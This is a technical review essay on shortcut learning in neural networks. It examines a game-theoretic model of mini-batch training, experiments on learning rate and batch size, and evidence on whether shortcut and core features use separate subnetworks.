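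### Why random batches can change the outcome

In mini-batch training, each example interacts only with the others in its batch. Core-strategy examples can therefore receive the high payoff a when they happen to share a batch, even if they are rare in the training set. Shortcut-strategy examples never receive more than d. When the core strategy is payoff-dominant, these chance groupings let it spread from a small initial share of examples.

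Theorem 12 of Li and colleagues makes this precise. If the core strategy stays payoff-dominant throughout, w₁ + w₂ never exceeds 1 and the training set is large enough, the long-run outcome is that all examples use the core strategy. The proof packs the core-strategy examples into as few batches as possible. About τB of them are then enough for the strategy to start growing, where B is the batch size and

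τ = (a − b)/(a − d)

With the payoffs in the table's second row, τ is about 4.0. For batches of 128, 515 core-strategy examples are enough, however large the training set is. In full-batch training on 10,000 examples, the core strategy would need about 5,500.

If 515 examples in a large training set switch from the core strategy to the shortcut, the core strategy still has the higher payoff however the examples are grouped into batches. With these payoffs, that is guaranteed for training sets of more than about 2,100 examples. (The paper's formula gives about 1,000 because it underestimates how many batches can contain a core-strategy example.) Leaving the all-core state therefore takes more switches than leaving the all-shortcut state, so the core strategy lasts.

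Economists had already found the same reversal. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) changed the 1993 model so that players meet randomly chosen opponents and strategies spread according to the payoffs actually received. With these changes, the model selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one. Full-batch training corresponds to the 1993 model, in which everyone in effect plays everyone else, while mini-batch training corresponds to random matching in groups of B.

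The economics literature also shows that the reversal depends on whether any randomness remains, however little. According to *Random Matching in Adaptive Dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009), the payoff-dominant outcome survives even if players are rematched many times before they adjust, which leaves little randomness. The risk-dominant outcome replaces it only when the randomness disappears completely. Theorem 12 is similarly all-or-nothing. With the same payoffs and 10,000 training images, batches of 10 and batches of 500 have the same long-run outcome, although random grouping matters far less in the larger batches.

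The result is so insensitive because the proof counts only mutations. Any grouping of examples that could occur adds nothing to that count, no matter how improbable it is. For 515 core-strategy examples to outdo the shortcut in a training set of about 10,000, they would all have to fall into five of the 78 batches. The probability of a random shuffle doing this is below 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰.

Ordinary shuffles do not change the payoffs. Li and colleagues average each strategy's payoff over the batches in which at least one example uses it, and these averages exactly equal the full-batch payoffs if every batch contains both strategies. With an effective core share of 10% and batches of 128, only about one batch in 700,000 contains no core-strategy example. Averaging over examples instead of batches would change the payoffs by only about 0.01. Li and colleagues report that smaller batches reduced their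 network's reliance on colour, but the grouping effect in Theorem 12 is therefore unlikely to explain this at a batch size of 128.

Miękisz found that even with random matching, the outcome depends on the number of players and the mutation rate. If players revise their strategies one at a time and the mutation rate is small but fixed, a large enough population mostly plays the risk-dominant strategy. If all players revise at once, the payoff-dominant strategy prevails. A large population has the same effect as many rounds of matching, since both average out the randomness in who is matched with whom. The model of Li and colleagues falls between these cases because selection moves one effective example per step, while any number can mutate. Neither result therefore carries over directly, but Miękisz's results do imply that a theorem about vanishing mutation rates can give the wrong answer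 for a large training set with a fixed rate.

### Does the interference follow from the gradients?

In the payoff matrix, training on shortcut-strategy examples hurts core-strategy examples, but training on core-strategy examples helps shortcut-strategy ones. This differs from small gradient steps, where the effect is symmetric and two examples either help each other or hurt each other.

Li and colleagues also assume that the two kinds of tangent feature are perpendicular within the two subnetworks. To a first approximation, a step on an example with one strategy should then not change the network's output for an example with the other, so b and c should be zero. They are nonzero in the matrix because the model treats a step on a shortcut-strategy example as moving only the shortcut subnetwork, even though that example's tangent feature also has a core component.

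Li and colleagues are aware of the omission and argue that connections between the two subnetworks keep the cross-effect from immediately appearing in the loss. They cite research in which hidden layers contained structured information that the network did not directly use for its task. That research makes the idea conceivable, but it doesn't show that the effect is missing from the loss in the way the model requires.

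If b and c were zero, the core strategy would need an effective share of only d/(a + d), which is below 50% whenever the core strategy is payoff-dominant. Payoff dominance and risk dominance would then coincide. Once the shortcut had a lead, full-batch training would also favour the core feature in the long run, and the contrast between the two theorems would disappear. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that separating the two features more cleanly could make the core strategy both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

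### What changes when an example switches strategy?

The payoffs are also based on the assumption that an example's output depends on its current strategy. With γ = 0.3, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5, a shortcut-strategy example with the label +1 has an output of 0.53. If it switches to the core strategy, the formula gives an output of −0.05, and its squared-error loss rises from 0.11 to 0.55. In a real network, the output for an image can only change if the weights change, and all images share the same weights. Li and colleagues add a second-order term for the moment of the switch. They then assume that examples with similar strategies have similar outputs, which lets them treat the example as if it had always had its new strategy.

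Because of this assumption, the game leaves out gradient starvation. In the game, a red 2 that colour already classifies well has a large error again when it switches to the core strategy, and it then contributes strongly to training the core subnetwork.

The rule that strategies with higher payoffs spread is also an assumption, because gradient descent has no step in which examples copy one another. Li and colleagues support the rule by citing experiments in which the gradient directions of deep networks adapted towards task-relevant features during training. But a shortcut is also relevant to the training task, so this adaptation could strengthen either feature.

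### Subnetworks, angles and memorisation

The model starts after two subnetworks have formed, so it cannot explain how they form. It assumes that each neuron is either a core neuron or a shortcut neuron, and that connections between the two groups have a negligible effect in the long run. Li and colleagues support the division by probing the last hidden layer of one small network, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the subnetworks train separately. They also attribute the interference γ partly to connections between the groups, although elsewhere in the derivation they assume that the total effect of these connections is negligible.

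In Li and colleagues' model, each strategy keeps a fixed angle to the update throughout training. They reject the standard kernel analysis because it freezes the tangent features, and their model lets examples switch between two directions. But neither direction can rotate, and an example cannot rely on colour and shape in changing proportions. Fixed angles also mean that more training on the shortcut subnetwork always increases the output of shortcut-strategy examples. In the two-weight model, the shortcut weight peaks after the third step and then shrinks, but those later steps would still count towards w₂ as further progress on the shortcut.

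Neither of the game's strategies covers memorisation. Li and colleagues give each subnetwork some connections for modelling noise, but noise enters the game only through the mutation rate. Once the network has memorised the details unique to one image of a red 7, that image produces almost no error and no longer pushes the weights towards either feature.

If the explanation of mutation is right, examples that rely on colour should switch more often than examples that rely on shape, because relying on colour requires the network to memorise noise. Suppose that shortcut-strategy examples switch at rate ε and core-strategy examples at the much lower rate ε². In the case with 100 examples, the probability of leaving the all-shortcut state is then of order ε⁵⁶ and the probability of leaving the all-core state is of order ε⁹⁰, so the core strategy would win even in full-batch training. A constant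 ratio between the rates, such as two to one, would give the same limit as equal rates.

### Long-run limits and finite training

Both theorems describe the outcome of unlimited training as the mutation rate, ε, approaches zero. In the proof, the time to reach the selected outcome grows at most like ε⁻ᵏ × log(1/ε), where k is the number of switches needed to leave the other stable state. For full-batch training with the 55% threshold, k is 45 with 100 examples and about 4,500 with 10,000. Dividing ε by 10 multiplies the bound for 100 examples by more than 10⁴⁵. The mutation rate can't be large either, because selection moves only one effective example per step. With 10,000 training examples, random switching outweighs selection near the two extremes unless ε is below about 1 in 10,000.

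In a training run of ordinary length, the starting shares would therefore matter much more than stochastic stability. If 10% of the examples begin with the core strategy, their effective share is far below the threshold early in training, and selection moves the population towards the shortcut whether or not the gradients come from mini-batches. This explanation agrees with the shortcut's early lead in experiments, but it does not depend on either theorem.

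The theorems also require w₁ and w₂ to stay within their limits at every step, but the predicted outcomes tend to push these values past those limits. Under full-batch training, an all-shortcut population keeps increasing w₂. With γ = 0.3 and w₁ held at 0.1, the shortcut stops being risk-dominant when w₂ reaches about 0.42, while shortcut-strategy examples still have more than half of their original error. Under mini-batch training, an all-core population keeps increasing w₁, and the core strategy stops being payoff-dominant once w₁ passes 0.56 if w₂ stays at 0.3. Li and colleagues prove that the population still converges when w₁ and w₂ change during training, but only if every payoff matrix in that process selects the same outcome.

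## Does the noise of small batches favour the core feature?

Networks trained in smaller batches rely less on the shortcut in the experiments that measure this directly. Larger learning rates have a similar effect, so the cause may be the size and unevenness of the steps rather than randomness itself. Theorem 12 can't settle the question, because ordinary shuffling barely changes the payoffs in the game. Li and colleagues also give a continuous version of their model, in which noise acts directly on the training.

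### Two kinds of noise in one model

A stochastic differential equation describes a quantity that drifts steadily while also receiving random pushes. Here the quantity is x, the core strategy's share of the effective examples:

dx = (core payoff − shortcut payoff) dt + σ dZ

The payoffs are the full-batch ones, a × (x − γ(1 − x)) and d × (1 − x + γx). Each dZ is a small random push that averages zero, and σ sets its size. Li and colleagues call σ optimisation noise and use it to represent the random grouping of examples into batches. If a push would take x below 0 or above 1, the model reflects x back into that range.

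Two more equations describe how much training each subnetwork has received:

dw₁ = (xa + γ(1 − x)d) × e^(−τt) dt

dw₂ = ((1 − x)d − γxa) × e^(−τt) dt

The rate τ, which is unrelated to the τ in Theorem 12, represents data noise. Li and colleagues reason that a network memorises more noise as it trains, which dilutes the signal from the real features. Unlike in the game, w₂ can now fall, because core-strategy examples push it down.

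### Data noise as an early stop

Added up over unlimited time, the factor e^(−τt) comes to 1/τ. Data noise in this model therefore amounts to stopping the training early, after 3.33 units at τ = 0.3 and after 1.25 units at τ = 0.8. Li and colleagues start their simulations at w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4. If γ is 0.5 and x stays at 0.2, the equations lead from there to these values:

| Data noise | Final w₁ (core) | Final w₂ (shortcut) |
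|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| τ = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| None | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The core subnetwork overtakes the shortcut subnetwork if training lasts long enough, so stopping training early preserves the shortcut's lead. More generally, the first part of Theorem 13 shows that, for a fixed x, the shortcut's final lead w₂ − w₁ never falls as τ rises beyond a critical value, provided that w₂ starts at or above (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²). Without data noise, w₂ would settle at this same value, so the shortcut subnetwork must start at least as trained as it would end up without that noise. A starting value of 0.4 meets the condition only if γ is at least 0.5.

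In the simulations, x varies too. With σ = 0.4, the core subnetwork overtook the shortcut at τ = 0.3 but stayed behind at τ = 0.8. This matches the direction of the network experiments, where adding Gaussian noise to the coloured digits increased the shortcut bias. But the simulation starts with the shortcut ahead and assumes that the signal decays, so the match is only weak evidence of why real networks behave this way. The equations also leave out the possibility that noise hides the core feature from the start.

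### Optimisation noise and a reversed inequality

According to the second part of Theorem 13, the expected final lead of the shortcut does not rise as σ increases if

(1 + γ)d < (1 − γ)a

This is the condition for the core strategy to be risk-dominant, and the proof needs the opposite. With w₁ and w₂ held fixed, x spends most of its time near 0 or near 1 unless the noise is very strong. The long-run density at x = 1, divided by the density at x = 0, is

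exp([(1 − γ)a − (1 + γ)d] / σ²)

The proof takes the expression in square brackets to be negative, but the printed condition makes it positive.

If we reverse the inequality, noise raises the average core share. With γ = 0.3, a = 0.99 and d = 0.67 (the second row of the earlier table), the average rises from about 0.5% at σ = 0.1 to 34% at σ = 0.4. It approaches 50% as σ grows further, because the random pushes outweigh the payoffs. Under the printed condition, the average starts above 50% and noise lowers it. For fixed payoffs, noise therefore lowers the average share of whichever strategy has the advantage.

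In the simulations with τ = 0.3, x fell quickly towards zero at σ = 0.1, while at σ = 0.4 the core strategy gradually took over. Noise alone can't make the core strategy take over if the shortcut stays risk-dominant. But the core strategy becomes risk-dominant once the shortcut subnetwork is far enough ahead, and noise can keep x away from zero until then.

It is unclear how this relates to batch size. Li and colleagues choose σ freely instead of calculating it from the batch size. The random pushes also continue at x = 0, where no example uses the core strategy and shuffling the examples could not change anything.

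### Full batches against batches of 128

Li and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on the coloured digits, with a little Gaussian noise added to the images, using either full batches or batches of 128. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss near zero. After full-batch training, the first two principal components of the tangent features still separated the images by colour and mixed up the two digit groups. After training with batches of 128, they separated the digit groups and mixed up the colours. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128.

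Li and colleagues take the small-batch network's higher accuracy as further evidence that mini-batches reduce shortcut bias. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence because only one ordinary test image in ten conflicts with the colour rule. If both networks made all their errors on conflicting images, the large-batch network would have a bias of 0.29 and the small-batch network 0.19, and swapping the colours would lower their accuracy to 73.9% and 82.5%. If errors were equally common on conflicting and consistent images, swapping the colours would not change either network's accuracy. The small-batch network could rely more on colour than the other if its errors fell on conflicting images and the other network's errors fell on consistent ones.

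A separate comparison is more useful because it measures the bias on conflicting images. The bias fell as the batches got smaller. However, batch size affects the number of updates as well as the noise. With 10,000 training images, one pass through the data gives 79 updates in batches of 128 but only one with full batches.

A test of the noise itself would keep the learning rate and the number of updates the same, compare the networks at equal training loss, and measure their accuracy on new conflicting images over several random starts. It could also add artificial noise to full-batch gradients to see whether noise alone can produce the effect. Noise may not be necessary for the usual benefits of small batches. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment by Geiping and others in which full-batch training matched mini-batch training once the loss included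 a penalty on the size of the gradient.

### Experiments with learning rate and batch size

A wider set of experiments comes from Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained most of their networks to 100% training accuracy at a constant learning rate, without weight decay. They then tested them on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. For CelebA they measured worst-group accuracy instead, using a pretrained image transformer. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates they tried:

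| Core feature and shortcut | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape and colour, ten classes | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digit shape and colour, ten classes | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Left digit and brighter right digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph and digit in the same image | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Longer parity and shorter parity | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
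| CelebA (worst group) | Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The learning rate mattered less in fully connected networks trained on images. On the combined photographs and digits, for example, such a network scored between 35.2% and 35.4% at every rate.

Barsbey and colleagues also varied the batch size in a ResNet-18, apparently from 100 down to 3. These runs are the most direct test of whether small batches help on data where the shortcut fails:

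| Core feature and shortcut | Range across learning rates | Range across batch sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Digit shape and colour | 72.3–92.2% | 68.4–90.3% |
| Left digit and brighter right digit | 88.1–96.4% | 85.4–96.6% |
| Photograph and digit in the same image | 24.3–47.5% | 26.0–46.2% |

The lowest accuracy in each batch-size range is close to what the same network scored with batches of 100 and a low learning rate, so the gains seem to come from the smaller batches. All the networks trained until they fitted the training set, which rules out differences in fit, but the number of updates could still differ.

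Methods that don't add randomness can probably produce this improvement too. On the coloured digits, adjusting the momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) raised accuracy to as much as 91.2%. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, reached 91.8%. Neither method makes the choice of examples more random. On the photographs with digits, focal loss reached only 40.4%, so the methods aren't interchangeable.

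Small batches and large learning rates also affected the hidden layers differently. Barsbey and colleagues measured how selectively the neurons in the last hidden layer responded to the correct class. On the photographs with digits, this measure was 0.38 with the best learning rate and 0.26 with the best batch size, although the accuracies were nearly the same.

### Confident mistakes on conflicting examples

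Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large learning rates to how quickly the network's outputs grow. Early in training the network follows the shortcut, so large outputs make it confidently wrong about the conflicting examples. If 10% of the examples conflict with the shortcut, and the margins are 2 for consistent examples and −2 for conflicting ones, the conflicting examples account for 65% of the total logistic loss. Tripling all the outputs raises that share to 99.6%. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two groups' losses grows exponentially as the outputs scale up.

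The two-weight model behaves this way. With η = 10 instead of 1, the first step takes the weights to (8, 5), which gives the majority a margin of 21 and the minority −11. After that, the minority supplies almost all of the gradient, and every step lowers the shortcut weight and raises the core weight. The model classifies the minority correctly after the fourth step instead of the ninth, although four steps at this rate can also move the weights much further than nine at η = 1.

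Barsbey and colleagues argue that large updates disrupt the shortcut, while small updates let a network keep it and memorise the examples that conflict with it. In ResNet-18, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the batch loss from conflicting examples during training. This supports their account, but the learning rate changes many things at once, and any of them could produce such a correlation.

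Their results also count against Puli and colleagues' suggestion that large learning rates help by keeping margins small and similar. On the images with two digits, the average loss on consistent examples was about 1/105 of the loss on conflicting ones after training at a small learning rate, and about 1/135,000 after training at a large one, so the large rate made the two groups less alike. On the coloured digits, the ratio hardly changed.

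The same mechanism might explain why small batches help. In the coloured digits that Barsbey and colleagues used, 2.5% of the images conflict with the shortcut. About 93% of batches of 3 contain no conflicting image, so most steps strengthen the colour rule with no opposing gradient. When a batch of 3 contains a conflicting image, that image is a third of the batch and produces nearly all of the error. A single conflicting image has much less influence on the step in a batch of 100.

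### Weak features and oscillating weights

Large steps can also make the weights swing back and forth instead of settling. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2023) proves that these swings can help a network learn weak features when strong ones are present. A network trained at a small learning rate learns the strong features but makes little progress on the weak ones, so it fails on test data that contain only weak features. A network trained at a large rate classifies such data correctly.

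A simple calculation suggests how this could work. Suppose that each step multiplies a feature's weight by 1 plus the remaining error times the feature's strength, as happens when the weight is a product of two smaller weights. If the strong feature's weight grows by 50% in one step and shrinks by a third in the next, it returns to its starting value. For a feature one-tenth as strong, the same errors make the weight grow by 5% and then shrink by 3.3%, a net gain of 1.5%. After 50 such pairs of steps, the weak feature's weight has doubled. With a small learning rate, the error would approach zero and the weak feature would stop growing.

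Oscillation can therefore overcome gradient starvation, but it is less clear that it would stop a network from relying on a shortcut. In the proof, the test data lack the strong feature, whereas when the digits' colours are swapped, the strong feature is present and indicates the wrong digit. A network could learn enough about shape to classify a grey 7 and still follow colour when the 7 appears in another digit's colour.

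### Noise that removes features

Chen and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that noise can prevent a network from learning its weaker features. They start from states that gradient steps cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are zero too, so the neuron stays inactive. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical. In either state, the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

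Noise can pull the weights towards these states because its effects multiply. A weight that grows by half and then shrinks by half is left with 75% of its original size, even though the two percentages cancel. In the linear network that Chen and colleagues analyse, a feature of strength s is never learned if

s < ηζ²/2

where ζ is the size of the gradient noise. Suppose that the shortcut has strength 3 and the core feature 1.5, as in the earlier example about noisy data. If ηζ² lies between 3 and 6, the network learns only the shortcut.

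In the calculation for oscillating weights, a feature one-tenth as strong also has swings one-tenth as large, so it still makes a net gain. In the model of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the noise has the same relative size for every feature, and weak features grow too slowly to offset it. A large learning rate could therefore help or harm weak features, depending on which kind of fluctuation dominates.

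The noise in stochastic collapse also differs from the noise in Li and colleagues' equation. It fades as a neuron's weights approach zero, so it can't restore them, whereas the noise in the equation stays the same size when the core strategy has almost disappeared and can bring it back.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, by counting the neurons that had neither nearly vanished nor become near-copies of others. Larger learning rates typically left fewer of these independent neurons. Batch size had no such simple effect, although the theory treats halving the batch size like doubling the learning rate. They suspect this is because each pass through the training data uses every image once and because the images were randomly altered.

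They also kept the learning rate at 0.1 for 10,000 to 40,000 steps before lowering it to 0.01. Networks that spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons and ended with higher test accuracy, even though accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. The test images followed the same distribution as the training images, so we can't tell from this result which features the networks kept. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues found that a high learning rate gave almost all of its benefit within 1,000 steps.

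### Simple features and simple solutions

Whether stochastic collapse favours the shortcut depends on how many of the examples the smaller network still has to fit. In the XOR model, the shortcut takes two neurons and the core feature takes four, so the shortcut can give the smallest network if fitting most examples is enough. If the network must fit every example, using the shortcut also requires memorising the examples that conflict with it, which can take more neurons than XOR itself. The core feature would then give the smaller network.

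Barsbey and colleagues' results fit this second case. The networks that relied less on shortcuts could also have more neurons pruned without losing accuracy. Some learning rates were high enough to improve both accuracy and tolerance to pruning but too low to make the hidden layer's activity sparser. Barsbey and colleagues conclude from this that sparse activity results from large learning rates and does not cause the other two improvements. They did not test whether the collapse of neurons explains why the networks relied less on the shortcut.

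Some evidence also suggests that small batches can encourage a different kind of spurious learning. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) studies models that process images and text, and adds private content unrelated to the task to their training data. On one dataset, the average cosine similarity between the gradients with and without this content rose from 0.92 for single examples to 0.97 for batches of eight, so the irrelevant content changed the updates more when batches were small. The paper attributes this to chance associations between the content and the task. In a batch of four, a random two-valued cue has a one in eight chance of matching all the labels or none of them. In a batch of eight, the chance is one in 128.

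Such coincidences change from batch to batch, so their effects on any general rule should largely cancel over a long training run, though a model may still memorise the content itself. Colour in the coloured digits, by contrast, predicts the label across the whole training set, and larger batches only make that correlation more consistent. The study also measures gradients rather than accuracy on data where a cue fails, so it does not contradict the finding that small batches reduce reliance on shortcuts like colour.

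## Do the shortcut and the core feature occupy separate subnetworks?

In small networks trained on artificial data, some neurons come to represent the shortcut and others the core feature, mostly late in training. Earlier, the same neurons can represent both. The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Whether the subnetworks are separate matters more for the game-theoretic account, which assumes they are, than for gradient starvation, where features compete through the network's output even when they share no weights.

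"Separate subnetworks" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Different neurons carry colour and shape | A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained to read one feature from the neurons' activity |
| Removing the colour neurons removes the reliance on colour and leaves shape intact, and the reverse | Switching neurons off and testing on new conflicting images, with randomly chosen neurons for comparison |
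| Colour and shape depend on separate weights throughout training | Tracking weights and gradients from the first steps onwards |

The game needs separation during training, because it keeps separate totals of how much training each subnetwork has received.

### Reading colour and shape from one layer

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the coloured digits and then froze everything below its final layer. They retrained the final layer twice, once to predict the digit group and once to predict the colour, each time with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight and so pushes most weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three (neurons 1, 10 and 27) kept nonzero weights for the digit group and one (neuron 14) kept a nonzero weight for colour. Li and colleagues say this validates their subnetwork hypothesis.

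This evidence supports only the claim that different neurons carry the two features, and only for one layer of one small network. An L1 penalty gives a sparse readout even when many neurons carry the same information. If two neurons carry an identical colour signal but one responds twice as strongly, the penalty is smallest when the readout uses only the stronger neuron, which needs half the weight. Neuron 14 may therefore be just one of many colour neurons, selected because it needs the least weight.

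The lack of overlap isn't surprising either, because a neuron drawn at random from the 32 would differ from all three digit neurons 91% of the time. The probe also replaces the original final layer, so it doesn't show which neurons the trained classifier was using, or whether the earlier layers compute colour and shape with the same weights.

Qiu and colleagues used a similar method to read out the shortcut and the core feature from networks trained on images. Very few neurons had large weights in both readouts. They conclude only that the features are perhaps disentangled, at least in the last layer.

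### Following neurons through training

Qiu and colleagues' parity and staircase data allow a more direct test. The shortcut and the core feature depend on different input coordinates, and each hidden neuron has one weight per coordinate, so a neuron's weights show which feature it uses. They tracked these weights in a network with 100 hidden neurons and a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. By late in training, the neurons had split into two groups. Almost all the shortcut neurons kept their largest weights on the shortcut's coordinates. The core neurons, whose weights were not concentrated on those coordinates at the start, gradually built up weights on the core coordinates.

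This is the best evidence that the two features can develop in separate neurons. Qiu and colleagues also explain why shortcut neurons might remain shortcut neurons. In their idealised model, a neuron whose shortcut weights are large enough compared with its core weights gets zero gradient on the core coordinates.

But their data make separation easy. They point out that real datasets may not separate the two features so cleanly, and in the coloured digits the same pixels carry both colour and shape. They also expect that proving the two groups of neurons stay disjoint will be hard.

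The features in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model also use separate coordinates, but early in training the shortcut comes to dominate every neuron and suppresses the core feature there. The competition therefore doesn't require two subnetworks. When the share of conflicting examples stays fixed, their preliminary experiments suggest that the network later divides into disjoint groups, one for the shortcut and one for XOR. Separation would then result from the competition, whereas in the game it is the starting point.

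Neurons can also change roles. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on coloured digits and compared how selectively each filter in the last convolutional layer responded to digit class and to colour. After about ten iterations, the vast majority of filters that responded more to class continued to do so, while those that responded more to colour were less stable. In a fully connected network trained with a learning rate of 0.1, a single large update could undo a neuron's growing reliance on colour. Barsbey and colleagues presume that errors on conflicting images caused such updates.

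In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, nearly all shortcut neurons kept their role. The two studies differ in data, architecture and learning rate, and which of these determines whether a colour neuron can become a shape neuron is unclear.

### Switching neurons off

The effect of removing neurons should depend on what they compute. On Waterbirds, removing the neurons that detect the background should raise accuracy on birds in the wrong setting, because the background no longer misleads the network. Removing the neurons that detect the bird should lower accuracy on both training images and new ones. Removing neurons that store details of individual photographs should lower accuracy only on the training images.

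*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment on a ResNet-50, treating each channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron. For each of the four groups of images, the researchers calculated the gradient of the group's loss with respect to every channel. They then zeroed the one, two or three channels with the largest gradients and measured how much the group's training accuracy changed. In a second version, they instead chose the channels with the largest weights, which are the same for every group.

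With the gradient method, accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and up to 2.15 points in the majority groups. Replacing the chosen channels with small random weights gave similar results, lowering minority accuracy by 2 to 12 points. The most sensitive channels within each layer appeared in several of the earlier layers as well as at the end of the network.

You and colleagues argue that these "critical neurons" memorise minority examples. Their comparison with new images partly supports this. The table shows the changes after they zeroed the channels with the largest weights:

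| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water: training | Landbirds on water: test | Waterbirds on land: training | Waterbirds on land: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, the effect appears almost entirely on training images, as expected if the network memorised them. For landbirds on water, the difference shrinks and then reverses. The standard Waterbirds training set also has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.72 points amounts to six images.

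Another possible explanation is that many minority images were near the network's decision boundary, so almost any disturbance would change some of those predictions. With all channels intact, the network classified about 97% of the majority images correctly, but only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels would show whether the effect is specific to the critical ones.

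Even if they are, they don't form a shortcut subnetwork. Removing a shortcut subnetwork should stop the network from relying on the background and so raise minority accuracy, but removing them didn't do this and had little effect on new images. They probably help to store exceptions, which neither the core nor the shortcut feature covers.

You and colleagues then fine-tuned the network alongside a copy of itself with 0.01% of its neurons zeroed, and trained the two to produce similar features. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.0% to 80.9%. However, they had also changed the classification loss from cross-entropy to squared error. With cross-entropy, the same procedure reached 71.3%, so more than half of the gain depended on changing the loss function.

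Last-layer retraining comes closer to separating the two features. Qiu and colleagues refitted the output weights on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The weights on shortcut neurons fell sharply relative to those on core neurons, and worst-group accuracy rose. Reducing a neuron's influence is a weaker intervention than removing it, but the result suggests that the last layer can adjust the two groups of neurons independently.

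### Training different layers on different data

A subnetwork could also lie mainly in certain layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by training some layers on data with a shortcut and the others on data without one. They divided each network into six blocks, with the final linear classifier as the last block. In one dataset, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit was random in the clean version and nearly always matched the photograph's class in the skewed version.

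Two networks begin with the same weights. One trains on clean batches, and the other trains on skewed versions of the same batches. After every step, the second network's early blocks are overwritten with those of the first. Its later blocks therefore learn from skewed data while adapting to early blocks that learn from clean data. A second experiment reverses the two kinds of data. Both are evaluated on clean test images, where the shortcut is no help, and yield two measures:

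encoding = error(all skewed) − error(early blocks clean, later blocks skewed)

forgetting = error(early blocks skewed, later blocks clean) − error(all clean)

Encoding is the error that goes away when the early blocks have not learned from the shortcut. Forgetting is the error that remains even when the later blocks learn from clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov divide each by the total extra error that the skewed data cause. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that total is 21 points, since the clean network has an error rate of 4.3% and the skewed one 25.3%. They then move the boundary between early and later blocks through the network to see how much each block adds:

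| ResNet-18 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |
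| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise their results by saying that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the core feature. How shallow the encoding layers were varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the second and third blocks of a small image transformer accounted for 80% of the encoding. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, about 60% came from the fifth block in all four architectures. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain why the first layer contributed so little to encoding, since it contributed more in networks trained from scratch.

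"Forgetting" is also a somewhat misleading name, because most of the information about the core feature is still in the hidden layers and the skewed classifier makes poor use of it. Across the four architectures and three datasets, the classifier accounts for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. In the CIFAR-10 example, when five blocks learn from skewed data but the classifier learns from clean data, only about 24% of the extra error occurs. The success of last-layer retraining is consistent with this.

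No single block of the ResNet-18 accounts for the whole effect. When only the fifth block learned from clean data, 66.0% of the extra error disappeared, but when only that block learned from skewed data, 5.1% of it appeared. Summed over all six blocks, the first measure (encoding) is 144% and the second (forgetting) is 11%.

These numbers fit a shortcut pathway that runs through many layers. Disrupting any one of several layers can stop the signal, so the separate effects can add up to more than 100%, even though no single layer can carry the signal alone. The numbers are evidence against a shortcut stored in one place, but not against the game's assumption that each layer has separate colour and shape neurons, because swapping whole blocks can't distinguish separate neurons from shared ones.

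### Why specialised parts might form

Parallel parts of a network can specialise even when they start out almost the same. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) studies networks whose pathways share an input and add their outputs together but are otherwise unconnected. The pathways train on the same squared error, so once their combined output is right for a feature, no error remains for that feature and none of them learns more about it. The pathways therefore compete to account for each feature.

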